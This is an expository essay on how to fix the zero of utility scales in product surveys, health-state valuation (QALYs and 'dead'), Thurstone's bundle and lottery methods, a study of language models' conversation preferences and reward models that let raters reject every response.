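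Chwalek, in *Examining the “No-Choice” Option in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, raises this concern about consumers who interpret the option differently. The solution is to choose the wording to suit the decision:

- "I would not buy any coffee maker this month" suits a forecast of total sales. The zero then includes the value of waiting, so the researcher should say whether the same offers will still be available later.
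- "I would keep the one I have" suits a company that wants customers to switch. Sawtooth Software gives the example of staying with a current long-distance phone provider. The zero differs from person to person, so the researcher should also ask what each respondent owns.
- "I would buy a different one elsewhere" suits a company that wants to know its share of a market. These respondents still want a coffee maker, and counting them as non-buyers would make total demand look too small.

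A survey can offer more than one "none" option. In Dhar's first experiment, students who did not want to buy could ask for more information or look for other brands. With one pair of speakers on offer, 25% wanted more information and 13% wanted to look elsewhere. When Dhar added an equally attractive second pair, those shares changed to about 10% and 39%. A single "none" box would have shown only a rise from 38% to 49%.

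## Death as the zero of health-state values

A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between a drug that keeps people alive and an operation that relieves pain. Health economists compare the two in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They give each health state a value, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0, and multiply that value by the years a person spends in the state. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative values.

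Suppose a drug gives one patient two more years in a state worth 0.5, and an operation improves another patient's health state from 0.5 to 0.6 for ten years. Each patient gains one QALY. If every state except being dead were worth 0.2 more, the operation would still add one QALY, but the drug would add 1.4. Adding a constant to the value of every year of life favors longer lives, just as adding a constant to every step's reward favors longer episodes.

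Health-state values usually come from surveys of the general public. Many of these surveys use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Three levels of severity for each give 243 health states, and a newer version with five levels gives 3,125. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents see two of these states and pick the better one. The experiment is easy to run online, but it reveals only differences in utility, in units that depend on the noise in people's answers.

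If $u$ is the utility estimated from the choices, this formula puts a state $h$ on the scale that QALYs need:

$$\text{value of } h = \frac{u_h - u_{\text{dead}}}{u_{\text{full health}} - u_{\text{dead}}}$$

Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the result unchanged. But the analyst has to know where being dead lies. If full health is at 0 and a state is at −3, three possible positions give these results:

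| Position of dead | Value of the state | QALYs from one more year of life in it | QALYs from curing it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| −6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving death from −4 to −6 doubles the benefit of keeping someone alive in this state and cuts the benefit of curing it by a third.

### Ways to place death

The simplest method gives the worst state on the questionnaire a value of zero, but this is only a normalization. On an asthma questionnaire, the worst state is severe asthma, which most people would prefer to death.

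Researchers can also offer immediate death as an alternative, much like "none of these" in a product survey. They then estimate its utility along with those of the other alternatives and put it into the formula.

A third method adds length of life to the choices. Respondents might choose between ten years with severe pain and six years in full health. If a year in full health has utility $\alpha$ and a health problem changes this by $b$, then $t$ years with the problem have utility $t(\alpha+b)$, and the state's value is $(\alpha+b)/\alpha$. The method sets the zero by assuming that a life of no length is equivalent to being dead.

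Time trade-off is an interview method for valuing a health state in terms of length of life. *Preference-based scoring algorithm to estimate societal utilities* (Hoogendoorn, Santi and colleagues, 2026) describes the version now in wide use. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in the state and a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at four years, the state's value is 4/10 = 0.4.

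Some respondents would rather have no years than ten in the state. The interviewer then adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the state, and again looks for the number of years in full health that the respondent finds equally good. An answer of four years means $10 + 10v = 4$, so the state's value $v$ is −0.6. The lowest possible answer is zero years, so no value can fall below −1. This floor depends on the design of the task. *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments* (Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2013) put ten years of full health before only five years in the state, which made the floor −2.

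Time trade-off can value health states without any help from a choice experiment, but it needs trained interviewers. Researchers therefore often use it for a few states and rely on choices for the rest. (The standard gamble is a related method that uses lotteries.)

Respondents rate full health, being dead and a bad health state from 0 to 100 on a visual scale, and the formula converts the ratings into health-state values. Many health economists reject this method because respondents don't have to give anything up.

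The last method searches for each person's dividing line between states better and worse than death. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* (Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2020), respondents first ranked the five dimensions of the EQ-5D by importance, and a computer used the ranking to order all 243 states. Respondents were then asked whether ten years in the worst state would be better than immediate death. Those who said no were asked about a state in the middle of the order, and each further question halved the remaining range. Five answers narrowed the location of the dividing line to a range of about 16 states.

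To turn this into a value, Shah and colleagues used utilities from an earlier choice experiment, in which full health was 0 and the worst state was −9.31. For a respondent whose dividing line was at −6.82, the worst state was worth (−9.31 + 6.82)/6.82 = −0.36. The method can't place death for people who prefer even the worst state to dying.

### Comparisons with time trade-off

Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout (2011), in *A comparison of methods for converting DCE values*, tested several of these methods on a questionnaire about asthma. They had choices from 263 people who answered by post and time trade-off interviews with 307 people. The last column gives the average distance between each method's values and the average interview values for 99 states:

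| Way of placing death | Value of the worst state | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst state counts as dead | 0 | 0.129 |
| Death as an alternative | 0.15 | 0.093 |
| Time trade-off value of the worst state | 0.43 | 0.075 |
| Straight line fitted to ten time trade-off values | 0.37 | 0.057 |
| Time trade-off data alone | 0.43 | 0.056 |

Ten interview values therefore did almost as well as the full set. However, the fitted line gives the best state a value of 0.92 instead of 1. Rowen and colleagues also fitted both kinds of data in a single model, with errors of 0.052 to 0.067.

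This test favors methods that use time trade-off data because it treats those values as correct. It shows how to reproduce interview results cheaply, but not whether those results place death correctly on the scale of health-state values.

The error also depends on whose interviews the researcher uses. Xie, Wu and Xie, in *Whose Time Trade-Off Should Be Used?*, compared 252 respondents' own time trade-off answers with those of 251 other people. The two groups gave the worst state similar average values, −0.26 and −0.24, but anchoring with respondents' own answers gave smaller errors across three methods (0.127–0.181 against 0.146–0.203).

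### Immediate death and a life of no length

If people thought about death as the QALY model assumes, immediate death would have the same utility as a life of zero length. Norman, Mulhern and Viney (2016), in *The impact of different DCE-based approaches when anchoring utility scores*, checked this with two Australian surveys, one of 1,031 people and one of 973. Each question offered two lives of stated lengths and immediate death, and respondents marked the best and the worst. The same answers gave very different values depending on how the analysis treated death:

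| Treatment of death | Value of the worst state (three levels) | States worse than dead (three levels) | States worse than dead (five levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and use only choices between the two lives | −0.87 | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Count it as a life of zero length | −0.62 | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Give it a utility of its own, for lives of ten years | −0.40 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Put zero at the state that people prefer to death half the time | −0.32 | 6.2% | 0.9% |

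All four treatments ranked the states almost identically, so the ranking could not show which zero was right.

In the third row, for the three-level survey, a year of full health had a utility of 0.22 and immediate death −0.82. Respondents therefore treated immediate death as worse than a life of zero length by the equivalent of 3.8 years of full health. This makes a state's value depend on how long it lasts, because avoiding immediate death is a one-time benefit. The worst state is worth −0.40 if it lasts ten years, but +0.33 if it lasts two. Norman and colleagues found no way to get a single value for each state from this model, so they considered it unlikely to be useful for calculating QALYs.

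The wording may explain part of the gap. *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation* points out that *dead* always refers to a state, but *death* can also mean an event. Someone offered "immediate death" may think about the shock of dying today or about the people they would leave behind.

Another possible explanation is that people care less about years further in the future. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, tested this with 970 respondents in Trinidad and Tobago. Each respondent compared 18 pairs of health states, then compared one state from each pair with a third option. This was a shorter life in full health in 15 cases and immediate death in the other three. The table shows the value of the worst state under each combination of assumptions:

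| Weight of future years | Immediate death set to zero | Life of no length set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.34 | −1.03 |
| Later years count less | −0.21 | −0.54 |

In the first row, curing the worst state for a year would gain 0.66 QALYs if zero is immediate death, but 2.03 if zero is a life of no length. Discounting narrowed the gap between the two zeros. When zero was a life of no length, immediate death had a utility of −2.1 without discounting and −0.28 with it.

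At the estimated discount rate of 23% a year, ten years count only about 4.3 times as much as one year. If someone finds ten years in a state as good as four years in full health, the state is worth 0.40 without discounting and 0.67 with it. The years people give up are distant ones, which they value less, so an analyst who ignores discounting will set the values too low.

Discounting future years and giving a life of zero length a value of zero produced −0.54, the closest result to the country's time trade-off value of −0.61. Pullenayegum and colleagues therefore recommend this combination and suggest dropping questions about immediate death. But the match doesn't show that −0.54 is correct, because the usual time trade-off calculation doesn't discount future years.

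### Averages that a few people can move

A visual scale or a personal search places death separately for each respondent, and the analyst then has to average the results. Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, asked 1,450 people in the UK to rate full health, the worst state and being dead. One person rated them 100, 10 and 99. Rescaling these ratings so that dead is 0 and full health is 1 gives the worst state a value of (10 − 99)/(100 − 99) = −89, which alone lowered the sample average by 0.06.

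The average value of the worst state was −0.119. Removing eight people with extreme answers raised it to 0.102, which moved the state from worse than dead to better than dead. Averaging the ratings before applying the formula gives 0.14 without removing anyone. Whether the state is rated worse than dead therefore depends on the order of calculation, which has little to do with people's preferences.

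The same thing happened in *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, a small study that searched for where death fell on each person's scale of health-state values. Replacing every value below −1 with −1 raised the worst state's average from −1.6 to 0.05. Only 38% of respondents preferred being dead to the worst state.

### People who never choose death

Some people would not choose death over even the worst state. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) asked 282 people in England aged 65 or over to judge states that differed in attributes such as love, security and independence. Of these people, 74% never rated a state as worse than death, and 14% volunteered that life is always worth living, often adding that it is God-given.

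Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a person prefers a state to death 99% of the time, the utility gap between the two is 4.6. At 99.9% the gap is 6.9, and at exactly 100% it is infinite. Someone who on principle never chooses death therefore has no finite utility for it, and the formula can't use death as the zero. A model fitted to the whole sample still gives death a finite utility, because it treats these people as ordinary respondents whose random errors happened to favor life.

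Flynn and colleagues resampled their data to vary the share of people who rated at least one state as worse than death. As it rose from 10% to 75%, the value of the worst state fell from 0.26 to −0.13. Its sign thus depended on how many people in the sample were willing to choose death at all. (They used these data only as an illustration, since the questionnaire was not meant for calculating QALYs.)

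Ramos-Goñi and colleagues found a much smaller effect among 400 people in Barcelona. About half rated at least one EQ-5D state as worse than dead, and a model of their answers alone gave values similar to those from the whole sample. Leaving out the other half is hard to justify if the values are meant to represent the public, even where it makes little difference. Some people might also refuse to ever choose confinement to bed, and that would not normally be a reason to exclude them.

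Respondents may also refuse to choose death because none of the states on offer is bad enough. Shah and colleagues asked everyone who preferred the worst EQ-5D state to immediate death whether they could think of anything worse than dying. More than half could, and most of these described a vegetative state or severe brain damage. For those who could, death has a finite utility below that of the questionnaire's worst state.

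People who refuse on principle to choose death may still accept a shorter life in better health. If they find eight years in full health as good as ten years in a worse health state, the value of that state is 0.8, and they never had to choose death. This is a strong argument for including length of life in the choices, but it fails for people who won't give up any time at all.

Shah and colleagues saw signs of this when respondents valued the health of a ten-year-old child. Respondents seemed to pay more attention to how long the child would live than to the child's health problems, so the model gave some worse states higher values than better ones. Someone might refuse to shorten a child's life by even a day to spare the child ten years of severe pain. This person more likely feels they have no right to shorten the child's life than values severe pain as highly as full health, which is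 what the answer would literally imply. If so, the answer expresses a rule about what one may choose, and we cannot infer a utility from it.

The study's 299 main interviews covered both the respondent's own health and the child's. The table shows how many people put the worst state above death:

| Method | Own health | Child's health |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 23% | 42% |
| Visual scale | 37% | 70% |
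| Search for the position of death | 23% | 33% |

Shah and colleagues emphasize that all the methods gave higher values for the child. The methods were less consistent about where zero lies. Only 53% of respondents put the worst state on the same side of death in all three tasks for their own health, and 37% did so for the child's.

### Whether the zero has to be death

Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, challenge the assumption that QALYs require dead to be at zero. They are clearly right about treatments that don't affect how long people live, because the zero cancels when we subtract one state's value from another's, and the analyst needs only a common unit. But to compare a treatment that extends life with one that improves it, someone still has to decide what an extra year in each state is worth, whether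 or not the survey mentions death.

*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* argues that giving death a value of zero for every person doesn't make their values comparable. One person may lose far more by dying than another, yet the scale sets the distance from dead to full health at 1 for both. Averaging their values therefore involves a judgment that these distances should count equally, which we can't infer from their choices.

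### Current practice

The main EQ-5D protocols use time trade-off to place death on the scale. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, estimated the English values from interviews with 996 people, who each completed ten time trade-off tasks and seven choices between states. A single model combining both kinds of data put 5.1% of the 3,125 states below zero, compared with over a third in the older three-level value set. Both the questionnaire and the method had changed, so the way death was anchored may not explain the whole drop.

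Researchers valuing children's health collect more of their data from choices that don't mention time, and use time trade-off for a few states. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong* used it for ten. Because time trade-off can't produce values below −1, the paper's model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower".

Questionnaires about a single disease also need an anchor at the top, because someone with no symptoms of the disease may not be in full health. Hoogendoorn and colleagues surveyed 500 people online about cognitive problems in schizophrenia and interviewed some of them using time trade-off. The best state was worth 0.992 and the worst 0.292, so they rescaled the choice results to fit between these values. A state halfway between the best and worst on the choice scale is therefore worth 0.642.

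Other projects rely on choices that include length of life. An Australian team plans to use such choices in *A new health economic measure for improving the health and wellbeing*, which concerns older people receiving care such as rehabilitation. The EQ-HWB, a newer questionnaire that covers wellbeing as well as health, has no recommended valuation method yet, according to *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*.

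## Finding the zero from bundles and lotteries

An outside option can set the zero only if some people choose it, and hardly anyone turns down a birthday present. In *The rational origin for measuring subjective values* (1957), Louis Thurstone and Lyle Jones instead asked people to choose between single gifts and pairs of gifts, and worked out from those choices where receiving nothing would lie on the scale.

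### What a second gift adds

Suppose an analyst has fitted a score to each gift and to the pair, and each score is the true utility $v$ plus an unknown constant $c$:

$$s_A = v(A)+c, \qquad s_B = v(B)+c, \qquad s_{AB} = v(A \text{ and } B)+c$$

Receiving nothing has a utility of zero, so its score would be $c$. Now assume that the values of the gifts add up, so that $v(A \text{ and } B) = v(A)+v(B)$. The two single scores together contain the constant twice, and the pair's score contains it once. Subtracting leaves

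$$c = s_A + s_B - s_{AB}$$

With scores of 2.0 for A, 1.4 for B and 2.9 for both, $c$ is 0.5, and the utilities are 1.5, 0.9 and 2.4. Adding 5 to every score would raise $c$ to 5.5 and leave the utilities unchanged.

Substituting the formula for $c$ into $v(A) = s_A - c$ gives $v(A) = s_{AB} - s_B$. The method therefore measures a gift's utility by how much the gift adds to the score of another gift. It also works for things people don't want. If A and B together score lower than A alone, B has a negative utility.

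Few people would pick A over A and B together, so we learn little from that comparison about how much B adds to the score. Comparing the pair with a third gift, C, is more useful. If people choose C over the pair half the time, C and the pair have the same score.

Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* mentions an experiment in his Chapel Hill laboratory that determined the zero point of a utility scale and showed that subjective values are additive. The zero point is accurate only to the extent that the values are additive.

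### When the values do not add up

Suppose the true utilities are still 1.5 and 0.9, but B is worth only 0.6 to someone who already has A. The pair is then worth 2.1 and scores 2.6. The formula gives $c = 2.0 + 1.4 - 2.6 = 0.8$ instead of 0.5, because it adds the shortfall of 0.3 to the constant. The zero is too high, so every utility comes out 0.3 too low. A small present with a true utility of 0.2 would get −0.1, as if people would rather not have it. Gifts that are worth more together, such as a flashlight and batteries, cause the opposite error.

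Gulliksen (1955), in *Measurement of Subjective Values*, had already tried to predict people's preferences for combinations of foods from their preferences for the separate items. He tested four laws for how the values combine: additive, square root, logarithmic and negative exponential. The negative exponential law, in which each addition brings less value than the one before, fitted best, but not markedly better than the others.

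That is awkward for anyone who wants a zero, because laws that fit about equally well can put it in different places. One way to write a law of diminishing returns is

$$v(A \text{ and } B) = v(A) + v(B) - \frac{v(A)\,v(B)}{L}$$

where $L$ is the most that any collection of items could be worth. An item worth half of $L$ then closes half of whatever distance to $L$ remains. This table applies the formula to the original scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 2.9:

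| Assumed limit $L$ | Constant $c$ | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (values add up) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 2.58 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 3.12 |

Every row fits the three scores perfectly because, with only two gifts, the analyst estimates two utilities from two independent differences between scores. That leaves no further difference to test the law against.

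With more gifts, the analyst can test additivity. Four gifts and their six pairs make ten items, with nine independent gaps between them. The additive model has only four utilities to fit all nine gaps, which leaves five checks. If additivity fails, different pairs will usually give different values of $c$. The analyst can fit the additive model and a looser one that gives each pair its own value, then check whether the looser model fits significantly better. This is a nested model comparison, because the additive model is a special case of the looser one.

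Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, presents three methods that may locate the zero through nested comparisons. He also discusses how a missing zero affects the study of differences between people. If tea and coffee are the only items and we center each person's scores on zero, one score is always the negative of the other. The two scores then have a correlation of −1 across people, even if everyone who loves tea also loves coffee.

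But a nested comparison can't detect every failure. Suppose people enjoy being remembered on their birthday, and this adds 0.3 to the value of any present, however many items it contains. Then A and B are worth 1.5 and 0.9 on their own but only 2.1 together, as in the earlier example. Every other pair is also worth 0.3 less than the sum of its separate values, so all the pairs give the same constant, which is wrong by 0.3, and additivity passes the test. The method has found the value of an empty present, which is better than no present. Health researchers found a similar gap between a life of no length and immediate death.

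People might also judge a bundle by its average quality instead of its total. Gifts worth 1.5 and 0.9 would then make a bundle worth 1.2, and the formula would give them utilities of +0.3 and −0.3. This is just the sum-to-zero normalization, and it makes the lesser of two good gifts look bad. Testing more pairs would expose the mistake, because each pair would put the zero at its own average.

### Lotteries that can pay nothing

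*A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons* (Shuford, Jones and Bock, 1960) used people's choices between lotteries to measure utilities relative to receiving nothing.

The principle is easiest to see with a ticket that pays gift A with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. If people value a ticket at its expected utility, this one is worth $p\,v(A)$, and its score is $s_L = p\,v(A) + c$. Combining this with $s_A = v(A)+c$ gives

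$$c = \frac{s_L - p\,s_A}{1-p}$$

Gift A has a utility of 1.5 and a score of 2.0. A ticket with an even chance of winning it has a utility of 0.75 and a score of 1.25. The formula gives $(1.25 - 1.0)/0.5 = 0.5$, the same constant as before. People might well choose a modest gift over such a ticket, so their choices are informative without anyone having to prefer nothing to a gift.

The zero from a lottery depends on how people weigh probabilities. If they treat an even chance as a 40% chance, the ticket is worth 0.6 and scores 1.1. The constant then comes out at 0.2 and the zero is too low, whereas diminishing returns in a bundle made it too high. The pleasure of being remembered doesn't bias this method, because someone who loses the lottery really gets nothing.

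The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, so comparing them is more informative than repeating either one. Shuford and colleagues estimated the utilities of four birthday gifts from the earlier experiment and concluded that both methods gave the same origin and unit of measurement. This makes a large shortfall in the bundles unlikely for these gifts, unless the lotteries had a matching error.

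Four presents are not much to generalize from, and they may be an easy case because having a dictionary does not make a lamp less useful. Courses of a meal would be harder, since eating the first makes people less hungry for the second. As with "none of these", the zero also depends on what each person already owns.

### A zero for language models' preferences

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues set a zero point for utilities fitted to the choices of language models. They tested 56 models to learn which conversations were good or bad for a model, in a functional sense that leaves open whether the model is conscious.

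In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) describes how the researchers placed transcripts of two conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, which gives each conversation an average utility and a standard deviation. They also had models compare bundles of options. Williams takes the results to suggest that the sizes of the gaps between utilities have meaning, as well as the order of the utilities. Finally, the researchers used a technique for locating an absolute zero to give each conversation a positive or negative score.

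The published scores come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study. The table shows ten of the 18 kinds of conversation that Ren and colleagues list. The last column shows what would happen if the true zero were 0.4 lower:

| Kind of conversation | Published score | With the zero 0.4 lower |
|---|---|---|
| User shares good personal news or reflections | +2.30 | +2.70 |
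| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 | +1.72 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 | +1.10 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 | +0.53 |
| Nonsensical input | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| Help with deception or fraud | −1.13 | −0.73 |
| Low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 | −0.94 |
| Attempts to bypass the model's safety rules | −1.63 | −1.23 |

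Eight of the 18 kinds are above the published zero. Lowering the zero by 0.4 would put 13 above it, and raising it by 0.6 would leave six. The claim that attempts to bypass its rules are bad for this model would hold even if the zero were wrong by a fairly large amount, but the claim that tedious tasks are bad for it would not.

A formula like Thurstone and Jones's returns a constant for any three scores, even if the values are not additive, so finding a zero shows little by itself. The guide to the study argues that a zero suggests the model treats some experiences as actually bad, because relative rankings alone would have no natural zero. That argument needs evidence that many bundles give the same constant and that other methods put the zero in the same place.

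A zero based on bundles of conversations would mark an experience that makes no difference when added to another. It's far from obvious that models judge two transcripts by their sum rather than by their average or by the more striking of the two. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when models rated how each outcome of a gamble would feel on its own, their ratings showed diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts. The ratings became linear when the models could compare the outcomes. This is some encouragement for a method built on comparisons, but the finding concerns larger and smaller amounts of one thing, not combinations of different conversations.

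Even the value of a single conversation may not equal the sum of the values of its turns. *LLM retrospective preferences can diverge* describes an experiment in which a model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7 after every turn, and later chose which of two complete transcripts had been better to go through. As the title indicates, the two measures can diverge.

The wording of the question is another source of error. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested eight models on the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five prompt formats. The models' rankings carried over poorly from one format to another, with a coefficient of 0.348 on a scale where 1 means the format makes no difference. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. If the format changes the order of the outcomes this much, a zero from a single format could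 easily be wrong by a few tenths.

### Comparing models and ending conversations

Ren and colleagues use the zero to compare models. Their AI Wellbeing Index measures what share of a fixed set of conversations is not confidently negative for a model. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that the set contains 500 realistic conversations. The article also reports that Grok 4.2 was the happiest frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least happy, and that the smaller model in every family was happier than the larger one. Ren suggested to Gioino that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious tasks more boring.

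This comparison requires the zero to be right for each model separately, much as comparing demand estimates across cities requires that buying nothing be equally good in each city. If large and small models combined experiences differently, their zeros could differ even if they reacted to each conversation in the same way.

Consistency could also explain part of the difference between large and small models, since Ren and colleagues found that larger models make more coherent choices. Suppose a conversation has an average utility of −0.3 for two models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 0.6 for the other. The conversation is clearly negative for the first model, but its sign is uncertain for the second. An index that counts only confident negatives would then give the more consistent model a lower score, although the averages are the same.

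Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict behavior. They told models that a tool, end_conversation(), was available to them at any time. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with low utilities, although Williams notes that the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others.

This result supports the order of the conversations but not the position of the zero, because adding a constant to every utility leaves a correlation unchanged. The same is true of the average correlation of 0.47, across 42 models, between the utilities and the models' own ratings of how happy a conversation had made them. The researchers also optimized inputs, called "euphorics", using only a model's pairwise choices. These raised the average self-rating from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, which shows that the two measures move together but not where either one crosses from good to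 bad.

The self-ratings could also test the zero. On their seven-point scale, 4 means "neither happy nor unhappy", so conversations rated 4 should have utilities near zero. If they had utilities around −0.4 instead, at least one of the two zeros would be wrong. The rate at which models end conversations is harder to use, because leaving also means failing the user, so a model might stay in a conversation that is worse for it than nothing.

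### Whether the zero marks pleasant and unpleasant states

Williams objects that positive and negative scores may not correspond to pleasant and unpleasant states, though he doesn't dispute where Ren and colleagues put the zero. His objection covers even functional states, which play the same role as pleasure and pain whether or not anything is conscious of them. A perfectly estimated zero would not settle this. A model trained to refuse fraud might consistently rank helping with fraud below doing nothing, and the negative score would correctly describe its preferences even if nothing in the model resembled displeasure. Williams similarly points out that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how well a game is going and feel very little.

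He says the scores could instead reflect preferences, judgments about what is valuable, beliefs about feelings, or role-play. Asking a model which conversation made it happier may encourage role-play, because the question presupposes that the model can be happy. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, also told Gioino that it is unclear whether the models express their own feelings or represent what a helpful assistant would feel. Ren and colleagues accept that training could have produced the expressions of feeling. But Ren also pointed to traits that, as far as he knows, no lab trains for, such as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

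The conversation-ending test comes closest to showing that the scores work like pleasure and displeasure, since animals try to escape from what hurts them. But Williams suggests that a model may instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this judgment could lead it both to end a conversation and to report that the conversation made it sad. Ren and colleagues also did not test the positive side, for example by letting models prolong the conversations they scored highly.

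A separate experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It tested whether models do better work when an outcome with a high fitted utility depends on it. Neither the size of the utility nor the gap between two utilities was related to the quality of the output. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve it. Evidently, a utility can describe a model's stated choices even when the outcomes don't motivate the model to try harder.

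Evidence from inside the models is more favorable. Ren and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on the internal activations of twelve open models that predicted the models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did (82.9% against 84.6%). This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that it causes the choices. Williams cites later work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in one model's activations that tracked its preferences between tasks. Pushing the activations along this direction could make the model choose a task it would not otherwise have chosen, but the same intervention had no effect in a larger model. Williams regards such a common scale of value as only weak evidence of pleasure, because people and animals also have value signals that seem unrelated to how anything feels.

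He therefore proposes what he calls a painkiller test. A model would get three buttons without knowing what they do. One would push its activations in the supposedly pleasant direction, one would push them the other way, and one would do nothing. If the direction works like pleasure, the model should learn to keep pressing the first button, and to press it more when it starts from a negative state. The model would have to choose without writing anything in between, so that it couldn't infer its state from its own words.

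## Letting raters reject every response

A developer can bring the outside option into reward modeling by letting raters turn down every response. Rho and Lee, whose rejection thresholds came up earlier, do this in four steps:

1. Show a rater a prompt, several responses to it and an option to reject them all.
2. Record which response the rater picks, or that the rater rejects them all.
3. Set the reward of rejection to zero for every prompt.
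4. Train a reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under multinomial logit.

If the rater sees $J$ responses to prompt $x$, the model's probabilities are

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

where the 1 is the term for rejection. As in Berry's inversion, dividing the first probability by the second and taking logarithms gives

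$$R(x,y_i) = \ln P(i) - \ln P(\text{reject})$$

A response's reward is therefore the log-odds that a rater picks it over rejecting every response. If 50% of raters pick response A, 20% pick B and 30% reject both, A has a reward of $\ln(50/30) = 0.51$ and B has $\ln(20/30) = -0.41$. Rho and Lee call a response acceptable if its reward is above zero. In the model, this means more than half of raters would accept the response if they saw it alone.

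A developer rarely has many raters for the same responses, so the reward model learns from single choices on many prompts. Each rejection adds $\ln(1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)})$ to the training loss, so training lowers the scores of all the responses offered. Adding a constant to every score now changes the fit. With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that 9% of raters reject both responses, and with scores of −1 and −2 it predicts 67%. Both pairs of scores imply the same preference between the two responses.

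The method also fixes the separate constant for each prompt. Rho and Lee let the utility of rejection vary by prompt, because people may demand more of a factual answer than of creative writing. The reward is the response's utility minus the utility of rejection for that prompt. Two responses to different prompts that both have a reward of 1 therefore exceed what raters require for their prompts by the same amount, but they may not be equally good.

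### False acceptances in best-of-N sampling

With a meaningful zero, best-of-N sampling can return nothing when the highest-scoring candidate scores below zero. A false acceptance occurs when that candidate scores above zero but its true reward is negative.

Drawing more samples can make false acceptances more common. Suppose a language model can't write an acceptable answer to a prompt, and the reward model mistakenly scores 5% of its answers above zero. With one sample, the chance of a false acceptance is 5%. With 32 independent samples it is 81%, because the search selects the answer the reward model overrates most. On easier prompts, extra samples also include good answers that can outscore the overrated ones, so Rho and Lee limit their argument to prompts on which good answers are rare.

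They tested this on film reviews. They first trained a 270-million-parameter language model on 10,000 positive reviews to continue a review's opening words in a positive tone. They then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and generated two continuations of each.

Rho and Lee simulated the raters. A sentiment classifier estimated the probability $p$ that a continuation was positive, and the continuation's true reward was $2(p-0.5)$, which runs from −1 to 1. Rejection had a reward of zero. They added Gumbel noise to all three rewards and recorded the option with the highest result as the rater's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

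On new prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average true reward also rose. To reduce false acceptances, Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. They look for hard prompts by generating 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and keeping the prompts for which significantly fewer than 5% of responses score above zero. At their significance level, this means at most one of the 150 responses can score above zero.

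Let $F(r)$ be the share of responses to these hard prompts that score $r$ or less. The threshold $\tau_N$ for $N$ samples solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

The left side is the chance that all $N$ responses stay at or below the threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single response stays at or below zero. The best of $N$ responses is therefore as likely to exceed the threshold as a single response is to exceed zero. The thresholds were 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

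The system generates 16 responses and returns the best if it scores above 0.60. Otherwise it generates 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.75. If that fails too, it can refuse to answer. A faster version uses a threshold of zero both times. The table shows the results with up to 32 samples:

| Method | Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | Bad responses refused | Good responses refused |
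|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, calibrated thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |

(Each row adds up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.)

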